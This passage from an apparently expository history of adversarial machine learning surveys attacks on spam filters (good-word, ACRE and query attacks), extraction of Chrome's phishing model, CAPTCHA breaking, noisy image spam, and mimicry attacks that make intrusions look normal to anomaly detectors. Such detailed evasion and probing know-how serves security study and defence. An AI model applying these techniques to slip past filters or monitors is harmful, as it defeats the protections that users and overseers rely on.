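With feedback, the maximum entropy filter becomes more vulnerable than naive Bayes, because an attacker can use queries to find its few very strong good words. Lowd and Meek tried to remove this weakness by retraining the filter with a stricter penalty on large weights. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still more vulnerable than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that an even stricter penalty would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

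First-N looks like the better choice for most spammers. Against the maximum entropy filter, Best-N needs 11 fewer words per message but almost 65,000 more queries. First-N can also be quicker than its average suggests, as it found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 queries in over 60% of the runs.

These attacks are worth the effort only if the filter protects enough people. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for a spammer who wants to reach 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A provider can make the attack harder by limiting how many test messages an account receives. But once the attacker has a sign witness, most of the queries do not depend on one another, so the attacker can divide them among accounts. With a limit of 500 messages a day per account, an attacker could run First-N against the maximum entropy filter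 in one day with nine accounts, and Best-N with 138.

Even under a perfect limit on queries, a spammer could fool either filter with 256 words taken from spoken English, because this attack needs no feedback. Limiting queries therefore makes the disguise longer and easier to notice, but doesn't stop the spammer from fooling the filter.

### The cheapest disguise for one message

First-N and Best-N produce lists that a spammer can reuse. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek instead study how to get one particular message through with as little damage to it as possible. They call this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

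The attacker has an ideal message xᵃ, the one with the best sales pitch, and every departure from it costs something. In the simplest model the total cost of a message x is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the name of the product would have a high aᵢ and removing a filler word a low one. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers. The attacker knows the features and the costs, has one blocked and one delivered message to start from, and can send queries, but does not know the weights.

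A class of filters is ACRE learnable if some algorithm always finds a lowest-cost message that the filter delivers. It is ACRE k-learnable if the algorithm always finds a delivered message whose cost is at most k times the minimum. In both cases, the number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the description of the filter and the two starting messages. This excludes methods whose number of queries doubles with every added feature, such as trying every combination of words. The main difference from ordinary learning problems is that the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole filter.

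Some filters resist this kind of search. Suppose a filter delivers only two of all possible messages, and the attacker has found the one that suits him less. Every other message is blocked, so a failed test tells him nothing about where to look for the better one. Such a filter would be useless for email. The linear filters that people used in practice are much easier to search, because each word pushes the score in the same direction in every message.

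### Features that can take any value

If the attacker can vary every feature continuously, linear filters are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable. This means the attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as desired, for example within 1% for ε = 0.01.

The attacker first finds a sign witness for some feature f. Multiplying all weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker can treat the size of f's weight as 1. The attacker then runs a binary search on the value of f to find a delivered input almost exactly at the threshold. Moving f one more unit away from the threshold gives an input whose score is about 1 below it. Starting from this input each time, the attacker changes one other feature until the label flips. If feature i has to change by d, the size of its weight is about 1/d.

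Once the attacker knows the weights, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 6, and the attacker can change either a feature with weight 2 and cost 1 per unit or one with weight 3 and cost 2 per unit. Changing the first by three units costs 3, while changing the second by two units costs 4, and any mixture of the two also costs more than 3. The attacker then runs a last search to find how far the chosen feature has to move. Each search needs only a few more queries for each additional digit of precision, so the total number of queries stays polynomial.

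### Words that are either present or absent

This kind of spam filter registers only whether a word is present, so an attacker cannot measure the word's weight by increasing its value gradually. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever change a verdict in this setting (whether it has a "sign witness") is NP-complete. An attacker can check a proposed witness with two queries, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case.

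The proof turns subset sum, a problem known to be hard, into a question about a filter. Subset sum asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to exactly t. The proof uses those numbers as the weights of words in a filter, sets the threshold to t, and adds one more word with a weight between 0 and 1. This extra word can push a message over the threshold only if the other words in the message add up to exactly t. With weights 3, 5 and 9, the extra word matters if the threshold is 14, because 5 + 9 = 14, but not if it is 13, because no combination of the weights adds up to 13. Any method for determining whether the extra word can matter would therefore also solve subset sum.

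The attacker doesn't need this knowledge. Lowd and Meek show that linear filters with such features are ACRE 2-learnable if every change counts equally, so the attacker can always find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The algorithm starts from a delivered message and lists the changes that separate it from the ideal spam. It then tries undoing each change and replacing each pair of changes with a single different one, keeping every result that the filter still delivers. It stops when neither step works.

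The algorithm's disguise uses at most twice as many changes as the best one. Suppose the ideal spam scores D above the threshold and the best disguise needs m changes. Together those changes lower the score by at least D, so the strongest lowers it by at least D/m. If the algorithm stopped with more than 2m changes, it could not undo any of them, so any 2m of them would together lower the score by less than D. If those 2m changes were split into m pairs, at least one pair would lower the score by less than D/m. The algorithm could then replace that pair with the strongest change from the best disguise, so it would not have stopped. The full proof also covers changes that the two disguises share.

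The argument is based on the number of changes, so it holds only if every change is equally undesirable to the spammer. It gives no guarantee for a spammer who would rather add ten filler words than misspell the product's name.

### A thousand runs against each filter

Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of the algorithm on the Hotmail filters, 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The lists were the 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, and 1,000 random English words. The researchers counted how many words the attacker added or obscured in each disguise. Because they knew the filters' weights, they could compare this count with the true minimum.

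| Word list and filter | Median cost | Highest cost | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 | 723 | 1.136 | 261,000 |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 | 49 | 1.167 | 119,000 |
| Frequent words, naive Bayes | 34 | 761 | 1.105 | 25,000 |
| Frequent words, maximum entropy | 12 | 72 | 1.108 | 10,000 |
| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 | 759 | 1.120 | 23,000 |
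| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 | 64 | 1.158 | 9,000 |

Even the worst disguise needed only 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, while the proof allows up to twice the minimum. A short word list worked nearly as well as the whole dictionary. Against the maximum entropy filter, using a list of 1,000 frequent words raised the median number of changes from 10 to 12 but cut the number of test messages to less than a tenth.

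These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker found no sign witness and so could not start the attack. The simulated attacker could change only words in the message body, and sometimes other features, such as those from the headers, determined the verdict. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker would get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

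The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. The longest run took almost 6.5 million, and even 9,000 is a lot for disguising one message, since First-N needs only about 4,000 to produce a reusable list. Lowd and Meek say they designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, not to save queries. Its value is in the proof that hiding a linear filter's weights does not make the filter secure if an attacker can see how it classifies messages.

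### Other classifiers and copied models

Nelson and colleagues later extended the analysis to convex-inducing classifiers, which divide the inputs so that at least one of the two classes forms a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. These classifiers include linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour and flag the rest. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, summarise the outcome as showing that all these classifiers are vulnerable to probing.

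Their own attacks make no assumption about the type of classifier. The attacker knows which features it uses and the range of each, and can send a limited number of queries, each answered only with "accept" or "reject". In the simpler attack, the attacker starts from a few accepted inputs, changes them at random and keeps the variants that the classifier also accepts. The changes become larger as more of them succeed. After the last query, the attacker generates many new inputs by mixing pairs of accepted ones. In the second attack, the attacker uses the queries to train a substitute for the classifier, choosing inputs close to the boundary between the classes, where each answer is most informative. The attacker can then use the substitute to plan the attack without sending more queries.

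On ten datasets, three of them from computer security, classifiers that had seemed more than 90% accurate let through over 95% of the attacks on average. Sethi and colleagues count any accepted input as a success, even if it doesn't resemble an original malicious one, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. A spammer who changes an advertisement enough will get it delivered, but it may no longer sell anything. Lowd and Meek's cost function is meant to rule out successes of this kind.

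Training a substitute is a form of model extraction, in which an attacker copies a classifier from its answers to queries. Extraction is far easier if the classifier reports a score as well as a label. In the worked example, an attacker who could see scores would need six queries to learn the whole filter, one with an empty message to find the constant and one with each of the five words alone. In general, an attacker can learn a linear filter with n features in n + 1 queries. This also works if the filter reports a probability, since taking the logarithm of the odds recovers the sum of a maximum entropy filter's weights.

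By 2016 this mattered commercially because companies had begun to offer trained models as online services that anyone could query. Sethi and colleagues mention early work by Tramèr and colleagues that found these services open to attack through their query interfaces. A service can prevent the six-query shortcut by withholding scores, but First-N still works with labels alone.

### A secret model on a billion computers

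Companies also tried to keep their models secret, even when they had to install them on other people's computers. In 2016, *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, by Liang, Su and colleagues, examined one such model in Google's Chrome browser, which then had over a billion users. The model scored every web page for signs of phishing. Chrome sent the address of any page that scored 0.5 or above to Google's servers for a second check and treated the rest as legitimate, so a page that fooled the local model also escaped the second check.

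They ran the open-source version of the browser in a debugger and read the model out of memory while it was scoring a page, so they did not need to probe it with queries. The model was a logistic regression, like the maximum entropy filter, with 2,130 weighted rules built from 1,009 features. The weights were readable, but Google had replaced the features with hashes. A hash function turns text into a fixed-length code that nobody can reverse, although anyone can hash a guess and see whether the codes match.

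Most features were ordinary words, phrases or parts of web addresses, so Liang and colleagues could guess them. They hashed word sequences from text collections in seven languages and recovered 292 of the 432 phrases in under nine hours. Using lists of web addresses and systematic combinations of letters as well, they identified a total of 815 of the 1,009 features. They recovered 84.8% of the rules in full and another 9.2% in part.

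They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, either by adding features with negative weights or by removing ones with positive weights. Either method got all 100 past Chrome's classifier. Six added phrases lowered the score of a fake Chase Bank login page from 0.9986 to 0.2784. In log odds, the score fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, or about 1.25 per phrase. Adding phrases this way is the good word attack again, and a phisher can hide them as spammers do in HTML email. The test does not show that the pages would have fooled Chrome as a whole, because the browser also checked addresses against lists of known phishing sites, and the altered pages were hosted on the researchers' own server.

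Google could have chosen longer phrases, which are harder to guess letter by letter. Liang and colleagues doubt that this would help much, because an attacker can run real pages through the same extraction procedure and hash the resulting phrases. Closing the source or obfuscating the code would slow the attacker, but the model would still run on a machine the attacker controls. Keeping the model on a server is safer because the attacker then has to go back to sending it queries.

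### Noisy answers and the detection of probes

A server could mislead an attacker by sometimes answering queries incorrectly. Lowd and Meek concede that this noise would defeat their algorithms as written, but they don't think it would stop an attacker for long. If the filter gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. With a 10% chance of error in each answer, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the majority of nine less than 0.1%. The attacker then has to send five or nine times as many queries, but the filter's users also get a wrong verdict on about one message in ten.

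The filter could instead always give the same answer to the same message, right or wrong, so that resending it gives the attacker no new information. The attacker would then have to vary the message slightly, for instance with words that have almost no weight, and average the answers. A filter could also limit its deliberate errors to messages near the threshold, where they do the least harm to ordinary mail. Lowd and Meek object that this tells the attacker which messages are near the threshold, and those are the messages a sign witness search is meant to find. The deliberate errors also make the filter less accurate.

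Recognising the probes would avoid this loss of accuracy. Sethi and colleagues doubt that this can be done, because probes arrive through the same channel as other inputs and can look just like them. Their doubt is plausible for an attacker who spreads a few varied queries over a long period, but much less so for the attacks of 2004 and 2005. Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 versions of one advertisement to one user, and First-N sends the same barely blocked message thousands of times with a single word changed. A provider that compares incoming messages could notice such a series. Sethi and colleagues also say that checking inputs for approximate matches to a list of known attacks could stop their simpler method, whose attack inputs all lie close to ones it has already tried.

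Lowd and Meek's simulated filters didn't check for such patterns, so their query counts apply to a provider that doesn't check either. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to use more accounts, wait longer between messages or start from many different pairs, each of which needs its own search for a sign witness. The filter may also change in the meantime. Lowd and Meek left open whether the knowledge needed to defeat a frequently retrained filter today would still be useful tomorrow.

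## Altered images: CAPTCHAs, image spam and early machine vision

An attacker who wants to spread test messages over nine or 138 email accounts first has to open them. Yahoo discovered that pornography companies and others were using programs to sign up for thousands of free email accounts every minute and then sending junk mail from them, so it began asking each new user to type a word shown in a distorted picture. This kind of test, called a CAPTCHA, is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

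Most published work on deliberately altered images from 2003 to 2008 concerns pictures of text, either in CAPTCHAs or in spam sent as images. Very little of it covers altering a photograph so that a classifier misidentifies the object. The fake fingerprints of Matsumoto and colleagues are a different kind of attack, because the attacker presents a false finger to the scanner rather than editing the scanned image.

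A CAPTCHA reverses the usual roles. The defender, a website, alters the input to make a program misread it, and the attacker builds the classifier. The attacker has an advantage that spammers seldom have, because the website shows its images to anyone who asks. The attacker can collect thousands of them, label them by hand and train a program on exactly the distortions in use.

In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) aimed for a CAPTCHA that people would pass about 90% of the time and programs no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The limit for programs is based on comparing the cost of an automated attack with the cost of hiring people to solve the tests. It is so low because a program can fail and try again at almost no cost.

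By their estimate, a test at sign-up added at most 0.002 cents to the cost of each spam message, while the lowest estimate of what a message cost or earned was about 0.0025 cents. So even an unbreakable test at sign-up would not have made spam unprofitable by itself. A provider could raise the cost by requiring more tests as an account sent more mail.

### Finding a word with the help of a dictionary

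Yahoo's test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one English word on a cluttered background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words in overlapping pairs, and the user had to name any three. Mori and Malik (2003) attacked both in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter*. The Carnegie Mellon University group that designed the tests had published the program that generates them, so Mori and Malik could make their own test images.

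Their programs described a shape by the positions of points on its outline. For a given point, the program divided the surrounding area into rings and sectors, then recorded how much of the outline fell into each and in which direction it ran. The resulting description of the shape relative to that point changed little if the letter was slightly bent.

The first program read EZ-Gimpy letter by letter. It compared 30 to 50 points in the image with about 2,600 stored descriptions, taken from clean pictures of the 26 letters, and listed the places where a letter might be. It then linked each possible letter to those that could follow it on the right, and kept only the chains that spelled one of the 561 words in the test's dictionary. This left between one and ten words. The program bent the stored letters of each word to fit the image and chose the word with the best average fit. It got 158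 of 191 images right, or 83%.

The second program looked for whole words and got 176 of the same images right, or 92%. Gimpy required this approach because its overlapping words made single letters almost impossible to identify in isolation, even for a person. The first or last two letters of a word were often still clear, which narrowed the possibilities from the 411 words in Gimpy's dictionary to about 20. The program guessed one word of a pair, deleted its pixels and tried to read the word underneath.

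Mori and Malik's program found at least one correct word in 92% of the Gimpy images, at least two in 75% and the required three in 33%. They tested only 24 images, so the 33% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 53%. Even 18% would be far too high for a test that programs should almost never pass.

A year later, Moy and colleagues (2004), in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, solved EZ-Gimpy 99% of the time. They also solved 78% of images from Gimpy-r, which shows four distorted letters.

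EZ-Gimpy's 561-word dictionary made it weak however the words were distorted. A program that ignores the picture and guesses a word from the dictionary is right 0.18% of the time, 18 times the limit of one in 10,000.

### Separating the characters and recognising each one

Chellapilla and Simard (2004), in *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, attacked six CAPTCHA schemes without using a dictionary. They labelled 2,500 images from each scheme by hand and divided the task into two steps. The first, segmentation, is to find the characters and separate them from the background and from one another. The second is to recognise each character.

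They wrote a separate program for the first step in each scheme. A typical one turned the image into pure black and white, found groups of connected dark pixels and kept those about the size of a character. The program for Mailblocks, an email service, also cut oversized groups into two or three pieces. Ticketmaster drew crossing lines over its letters, so the program for that scheme thinned everything dark until the lines disappeared, then thickened what was left to restore the heavier strokes of the letters.

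For the second step, they trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of network that looks for the same small patterns all over an image. It had the same design for every scheme, and only the training images differed. If the program separates the characters correctly in a share s of the images and recognises a share r of the separated characters, it solves an image with n characters with probability

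s × rⁿ.

| Scheme | Images separated correctly (s) | Characters recognised (r) | Average length (n) | Images solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, second version | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, first version (EZ-Gimpy) | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.89% |

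Even the lowest rate is almost 500 times the limit. A program that solves one image in 20 can keep requesting new ones until it succeeds.

Google's scheme was the hardest to separate into letters, although it had no lines or textures. It only bent the letters and set them close together along a curve, so they often touched, and a program that looks for connected groups of pixels treats two touching letters as one object.

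In August 2004, Yahoo redesigned its CAPTCHA to use random letters and digits, which ended attacks that relied on a dictionary. But the redesign also dropped the coloured and textured backgrounds, and a program that read the CAPTCHA character by character succeeded more often than before.

Chellapilla and Simard conclude that most errors come from separation. This is true of four schemes in the table but not of Mailblocks and Register.com. On Mailblocks, separation failed in 11% of the images, and the network misread at least one character in another 23%. On Register.com, the figures were 5% and 48%. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on this, because an attacker could improve recognition by labelling more characters and retraining the same network, whereas better separation required new code for each scheme.

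### Why separation was harder

A network that receives one centred character only has to choose among some 30 letters and digits. To find the characters in a whole image, it must try many positions and reject everything that isn't a character, such as half a letter, the gap between two letters or a piece of a line. A training set can include every character in many distorted forms but can't cover all the other shapes the network must reject, so networks reported many characters where there were none.

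The program must then decide which of its candidates are real characters. In an example that Chellapilla and Simard examined, there were between one and four false candidates for each real character. With one false candidate for each of eight real characters, there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 candidates, and with three there are more than 10 million ways to choose 8 of 32. Reading order and the space each character needs rule out many of these combinations. Chellapilla and Simard suggested choosing the most probable of the rest, but they had no results for a program that did this.

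Recognition, by contrast, held up under distortions much stronger than any website used. In the 2005 study, Chellapilla and colleagues trained networks on 90,000 artificial characters for a given distortion and tested them on another 10,000:

| Distortion | Error at the mildest setting | Error at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by up to 45 degrees | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Bending of whole characters | 0.04% | 8.08% |
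| Small ripples along the strokes | 0.01% | 3.51% |
| Thin dark arcs across the character | 0.04% | 3.07% |
| Thick dark arcs across the character | 0.27% | 34.04% |
| Thick light arcs that cut the character | 0.01% | 1.16% |

The tests with arcs also included moderate rotation, scaling and bending. Only thick dark arcs made a character much harder for the computer to recognize, and at the strongest setting they covered so much of it that people couldn't read it either.

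The first comparison with people was unfair to them, because they had to read images of eight characters while the network received one character at a time. *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition* (2005) corrected this by having 44 employees of a large software company identify single characters in boxes. The network matched or beat them in all seven tests. It still recognised over 96% of the characters under strong ripples, while people began to do poorly at a milder setting. The network kept one advantage, because it had trained on tens of thousands of examples with the same font and distortion. This advantage is realistic, since an attacker can train a program the same way.

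The researchers concluded that CAPTCHAs should rely on separating letters, which they believed people did far better than programs. They designed images full of loose arcs that a program could mistake for parts of letters, and Microsoft used a similar version for Hotmail registrations. In a test, 38 people read one design with more than 91% accuracy and a more cluttered one with more than 89%.

These figures count single characters, but a user has to get all eight right, so they don't show that users met the goal of 90%. If errors were independent, 91% per character would mean people solved only 47% of the images at the first attempt. Errors probably cluster in the hardest images, which would make the true rate higher, but the published averages don't show how much higher.

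### The fall of a CAPTCHA built to resist separation

The Hotmail design lasted until the summer of 2007, when Yan and El Ahmad at Newcastle University found a way to separate its characters. They developed their method on 100 images and tested it on another 500 (*A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, 2008). It separated the characters correctly in more than 90% of the images and took about 80 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

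The method, which used no machine learning, first converted the image to black and white and filled gaps one pixel wide, which repaired letters that light arcs had cut. It then split the image at every column with no dark pixels. Within each part, it started from one dark pixel and marked all the dark pixels connected to it as one object, like the "fill" tool in a drawing program. It repeated this until every dark pixel belonged to an object. An object could be a letter, an arc or several of these joined together.

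The remaining problem was to tell arcs from letters. Thick arcs usually had fewer pixels than letters and lay near the edge of the image. Unlike A, B, D and 8, they never enclosed an area. Microsoft had kept the thick arcs from crossing the letters because people could not read the result otherwise, but this left the arcs as separate objects that a program could recognise and delete.

Yan and El Ahmad estimated from the separation rate that a complete attack would solve more than 60% of the images. That implies that a network would recognise about 95% of the separated characters, which fits the earlier results. They told Microsoft about the attack in September 2007 and, at its request, kept it confidential until April 2008. Meanwhile, a security firm observed a program that succeeded in 30% to 35% of its attempts to open Windows Live accounts. A remote server supplied the answers, and outsiders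 could not tell whether software or cheap human labour produced them.

Yan and El Ahmad had earlier solved the challenges in several other schemes almost every time by counting the pixels in each separated character. This worked because the distortion changed a letter's shape but not its number of pixels. The best commercial text-recognition software had failed on these schemes, which shows that designers learn little by testing a CAPTCHA only against programs that weren't built to attack it.

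*reCAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues (2008), showed users words that text-reading software had failed to recognise in scanned books, and used their answers to digitise the books. Designers no longer had to guess which distortions would defeat a program, because a program had already failed on these words. But that program, too, was general software, not built to attack CAPTCHAs. Later attackers trained programs that separated and recognised characters in a single step, so they no longer had to write new separation code for every scheme.

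### Advertisements sent as pictures

Spammers could exploit the same difference between human and machine reading by putting the advertisement in an attached picture, where a word-based filter could not count its suspicious words. Most mail programs displayed such pictures automatically. Spammers also filled the message body with harmless or random words.

Biggio and Roli date this trick to 2005. In *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006) report that in their own mailboxes, images appeared in 4% of about 21,000 spam messages from October 2004 to August 2005, and in 25% of those from April to August 2006. In a public collection to which users donate spam, the share rose from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006. *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection* (2007) reports a rise from 10% to 35% of all spam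 during 2006. The levels differ, as one would expect from different mailboxes, but all three sources show rapid growth.

The obvious defence against image spam was optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text. A SpamAssassin plug-in already used OCR, but only to check for certain keywords. Fumera and colleagues proposed giving the extracted text to the same kind of trained classifier used on the body of the email, since both carry the sender's message.

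OCR makes mistakes, and a classifier trained on its output would learn many meaningless misread words. A filter can avoid this by building its vocabulary only from the ordinary text in training messages and using text from images only when counting occurrences of those words. OCR is also slow, so Fumera and colleagues suggested using it only when faster checks were inconclusive, and storing the extracted text so that the filter wouldn't have to process an identical image twice.

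Spammers had not yet begun to distort their pictures, but Fumera and colleagues expected them to adopt uneven backgrounds and the methods used in CAPTCHAs. They thought phishing messages would stay cleaner, because an email claiming to come from a bank has to look professional.

### Noise against character recognition

The prediction came true within a year. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (2007), Biggio, Fumera and colleagues measured how much the noise helped spammers. They started with 1,779 spam messages with attached images that they had received between July 2006 and February 2007. They replaced every image with a version of one clean advertisement full of words from the plug-in's keyword list.

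They imitated three kinds of noise seen in real spam. The first gave the pixels of the text random colours and covered the background with short coloured lines. The second moved letters up and down over a background of random coloured shapes. The third drew lines in the background colour across the text, which cut the letters into pieces. Each kind had a scale from 0% to 100%, with 100% as the strongest noise at which the researchers considered the text readable. They built the scales by testing which settings made OCR programs misread more words and varying only those.

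The plug-in identified every picture without noise as spam. At full strength, the first and third kinds of noise reduced its detection rate to 0%, while the second reduced it to about 66%. The first kind was effective even at low levels. Cutting the letters had little effect until the noise level passed 80%, when detection fell sharply.

SpamAssassin as a whole did much better than its plug-in, which supplied at most 3 of the 5 points needed to block a message. With both its trained text classifier and its online checks switched on, the filter still caught 75% to 90% of the messages when the noise was strongest. The online checks, such as lists of known spam sources, contributed more than the text classifier.

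Timing may explain part of that contribution. Biggio and colleagues ran the test after they had finished collecting the messages, so the operators of these lists had had months to add the senders of the older messages. A filter doesn't have this help in the first hour of a new campaign. Every message in the test was spam, so the experiment did not measure how often the filter would block legitimate mail.

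When the original pictures replaced the artificial ones, SpamAssassin caught over 80% of the messages without the plug-in and about 6% more with it. By 2007, then, OCR with a keyword list helped only a little against the image spam people were actually receiving.

### Filters that look for copies, layout or noise

A filter can also detect spam pictures without reading the text in them. The simplest method is to calculate a short code, or signature, from each known spam file and block any picture with the same code. Spammers can defeat this by adding random noise to each copy, which changes its code. Near-duplicate detection instead compares properties that survive small changes, so a filter can use one known picture to detect many altered copies. This method depends on spammers sending the same advertisement to many people, and it can't detect a new advertisement until somebody has identified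 a first copy.

Other filters used general properties of the picture. Fumera and colleagues mention a 2005 proposal to detect text in pictures from the distribution of colours, the texture and the area the text covers. These properties can help separate advertisements, which are mostly text, from family photographs, most of which contain none, but they cannot distinguish an advertisement from a scanned letter or a screenshot, which are also pictures of text.

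The University of Cagliari group that had proposed the OCR classifier therefore tried to recognise the noise instead of the message, an approach described in a 2007 note published by the International Association for Pattern Recognition. In *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, Biggio, Fumera and Pillai used two measurements. One indicated whether characters had broken apart or merged, and the other whether specks and lines interfered with them after the program converted the picture to black and white. They tested the method on their own collection of spam pictures and called the results preliminary. In a later paper, *Improving Image Spam Filtering Using Image Text Features*, the group found that adding such measurements improved classifiers based on general image properties.

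A filter that combines OCR with noise detection makes both clean and distorted pictures risky for the spammer. OCR can read the clean ones, and noise in the distorted ones is evidence of spam, much as the spelling "p1lls" is once a filter has learned it. The method's reliability depends on how often legitimate pictures look damaged. Poor scans and heavily compressed photographs of documents also contain broken letters and specks, so a cautious developer would let noise raise a message's spam score but not block the message by itself.

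Image spam has since declined, according to Biggio and Roli, although spammers kept inventing other tricks. Reading text from images is still useful against hidden characters, as in Microsoft's filter.

### Hand-made noise and computed perturbations

People could easily see the noise in image spam and the arcs in a CAPTCHA, but the adversarial examples for deep networks that Szegedy and colleagues made famous in 2014 look unchanged to them. The difference comes mainly from how the attacker finds the change.

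CAPTCHA designers in 2004 chose arcs and ripples because these seemed likely to confuse any program, without knowing which one an attacker would use. Spammers' noise likewise damaged features that most OCR programs of the time relied on, such as unbroken letters on an even background. The exact colour of each pixel was random and did not depend on the weights of any particular classifier.

An attacker who knows the weights can choose every pixel deliberately. A linear classifier whose features are the brightness values of the pixels shows why this is so much more effective. If the attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, making it darker where its weight wᵢ is positive and brighter where it is negative, all the changes push in the same direction and the score falls by

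ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, an attacker can lower the score by 40 by changing each pixel by one step of brightness in the direction that reduces the score, which nobody would notice. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.2. Random noise would need steps of about 200, almost the full range from black to white, to typically move the score by 40.

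A deep network is not linear, but an attacker who knows its weights can calculate whether brightening each pixel slightly would raise or lower the score for a given answer. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the useful direction, then recalculates and repeats until the answer changes. Pictures allow very small changes in a very large number of features, but a spammer cannot do the same with words, since a message either contains "draft" or doesn't.

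An attacker who doesn't know the weights can do the calculation on a substitute model, as with spam filters, and hope that the picture also fools the target. Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker who supposedly knows nothing usually knows a good deal. For example, anyone attacking a network that names animals knows that its inputs are pixels and its training data were pictures of animals.

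In the 2007 Cagliari study, Biggio and colleagues used the errors of real OCR programs to decide which noise settings to increase. This was more targeted than adding random noise, but they did not calculate the effect of individual pixels. An attacker could have used the same method, because the OCR programs were free to download.

Whether the change must be invisible depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer can put an advertisement for shares on a visibly speckled background and lose only some of its effect. A website that shows a CAPTCHA even tells its users that the picture is distorted. Invisibility matters when a person might check the picture and notice the tampering.

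For both kinds of change, a developer needs to know how quickly a classifier fails as the alteration grows. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack, because a classifier that is more accurate on unaltered inputs may lose its accuracy sooner. The 2007 experiment tested ten levels of noise in this way. Cutting the letters into pieces seemed to pose little danger up to 80% strength, but at full strength it got every picture past the plug-in.

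## Making an intrusion look like normal activity

Unlike a spam filter, which learns from examples of both spam and legitimate mail, an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity, such as the requests a web server receives on ordinary days. It raises an alarm when something differs too much from that activity. This suits intrusion detection because normal activity is plentiful and new kinds of attack have no earlier examples to learn from.

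The main alternative was to check programs or network traffic for signatures, patterns found in known attacks. An attacker can get past a signature by changing the part of the attack that it matches. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, call this "child's play" and don't discuss it further. Toolkits such as ADMmutate and CLET soon automated these changes by producing polymorphic attacks, whose bytes differ in every copy. But the copies mostly still didn't look like normal traffic, so an anomaly detector could catch them.

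Anomaly detection produces false positives, because unusual activity is often harmless. It also gives attackers a clear aim, which is to imitate normal activity. They need only samples of that activity, because the detector has no model of attacks for them to work out.

### Harmless calls between harmful ones

Forrest and colleagues had proposed recording a program's system calls, such as requests to open a file or send data over a network, during normal use and storing every run of six consecutive calls in a database. A detector then counts any run missing from the database as a mismatch. One such detector, pH, also delays each call by 2ᵐ units of time, where m is the number of mismatches in the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches mean a delay of 1,024 units.

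In a mimicry attack, the intruder inserts harmless calls between harmful ones until every run of calls looks normal. Suppose a simpler detector checks pairs of consecutive calls against a list of normal pairs, which contains only open–read, read–write, write–close, read–close and close–open. An intruder who opens a file and writes to it would produce the pair open–write, which is not on the list. Inserting a read, which doesn't affect the attack, produces open–read and read–write instead, and both are on the list.

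Such filler was easy to find because the detectors recorded which calls a program made but not whether they succeeded, and a failed call usually changes nothing. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every call could serve as filler, with a few exceptions such as the one that ends the program. Almost all detectors also ignored a call's arguments, so opening the password file looked the same as opening an ordinary library file.

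The attack works only if the intruder already controls the program without having caused an alarm. This is plausible because an intruder can take over a program through a memory error without making any system call. The intruder must also be able to predict the detector's database. Wagner and Soto expected databases to be similar on computers with the same operating system and configuration, but they did not measure this.

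They also devised a general test for whether a mimicry attack exists. Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and M the set of sequences that achieve the intruder's goal, with any amount of filler. An undetected attack exists exactly when some sequence belongs to both sets, that is, when

A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

For detectors like pH, a finite automaton can represent each set. This simple machine changes state as it reads each call. Here the state needs to hold only the last five calls, because the detector checks them together with the next call as a run of six. An algorithm can combine the two automata and search for a shared sequence in polynomial time. The searches took less than a second, and a defender could run the same test before installing a detector.

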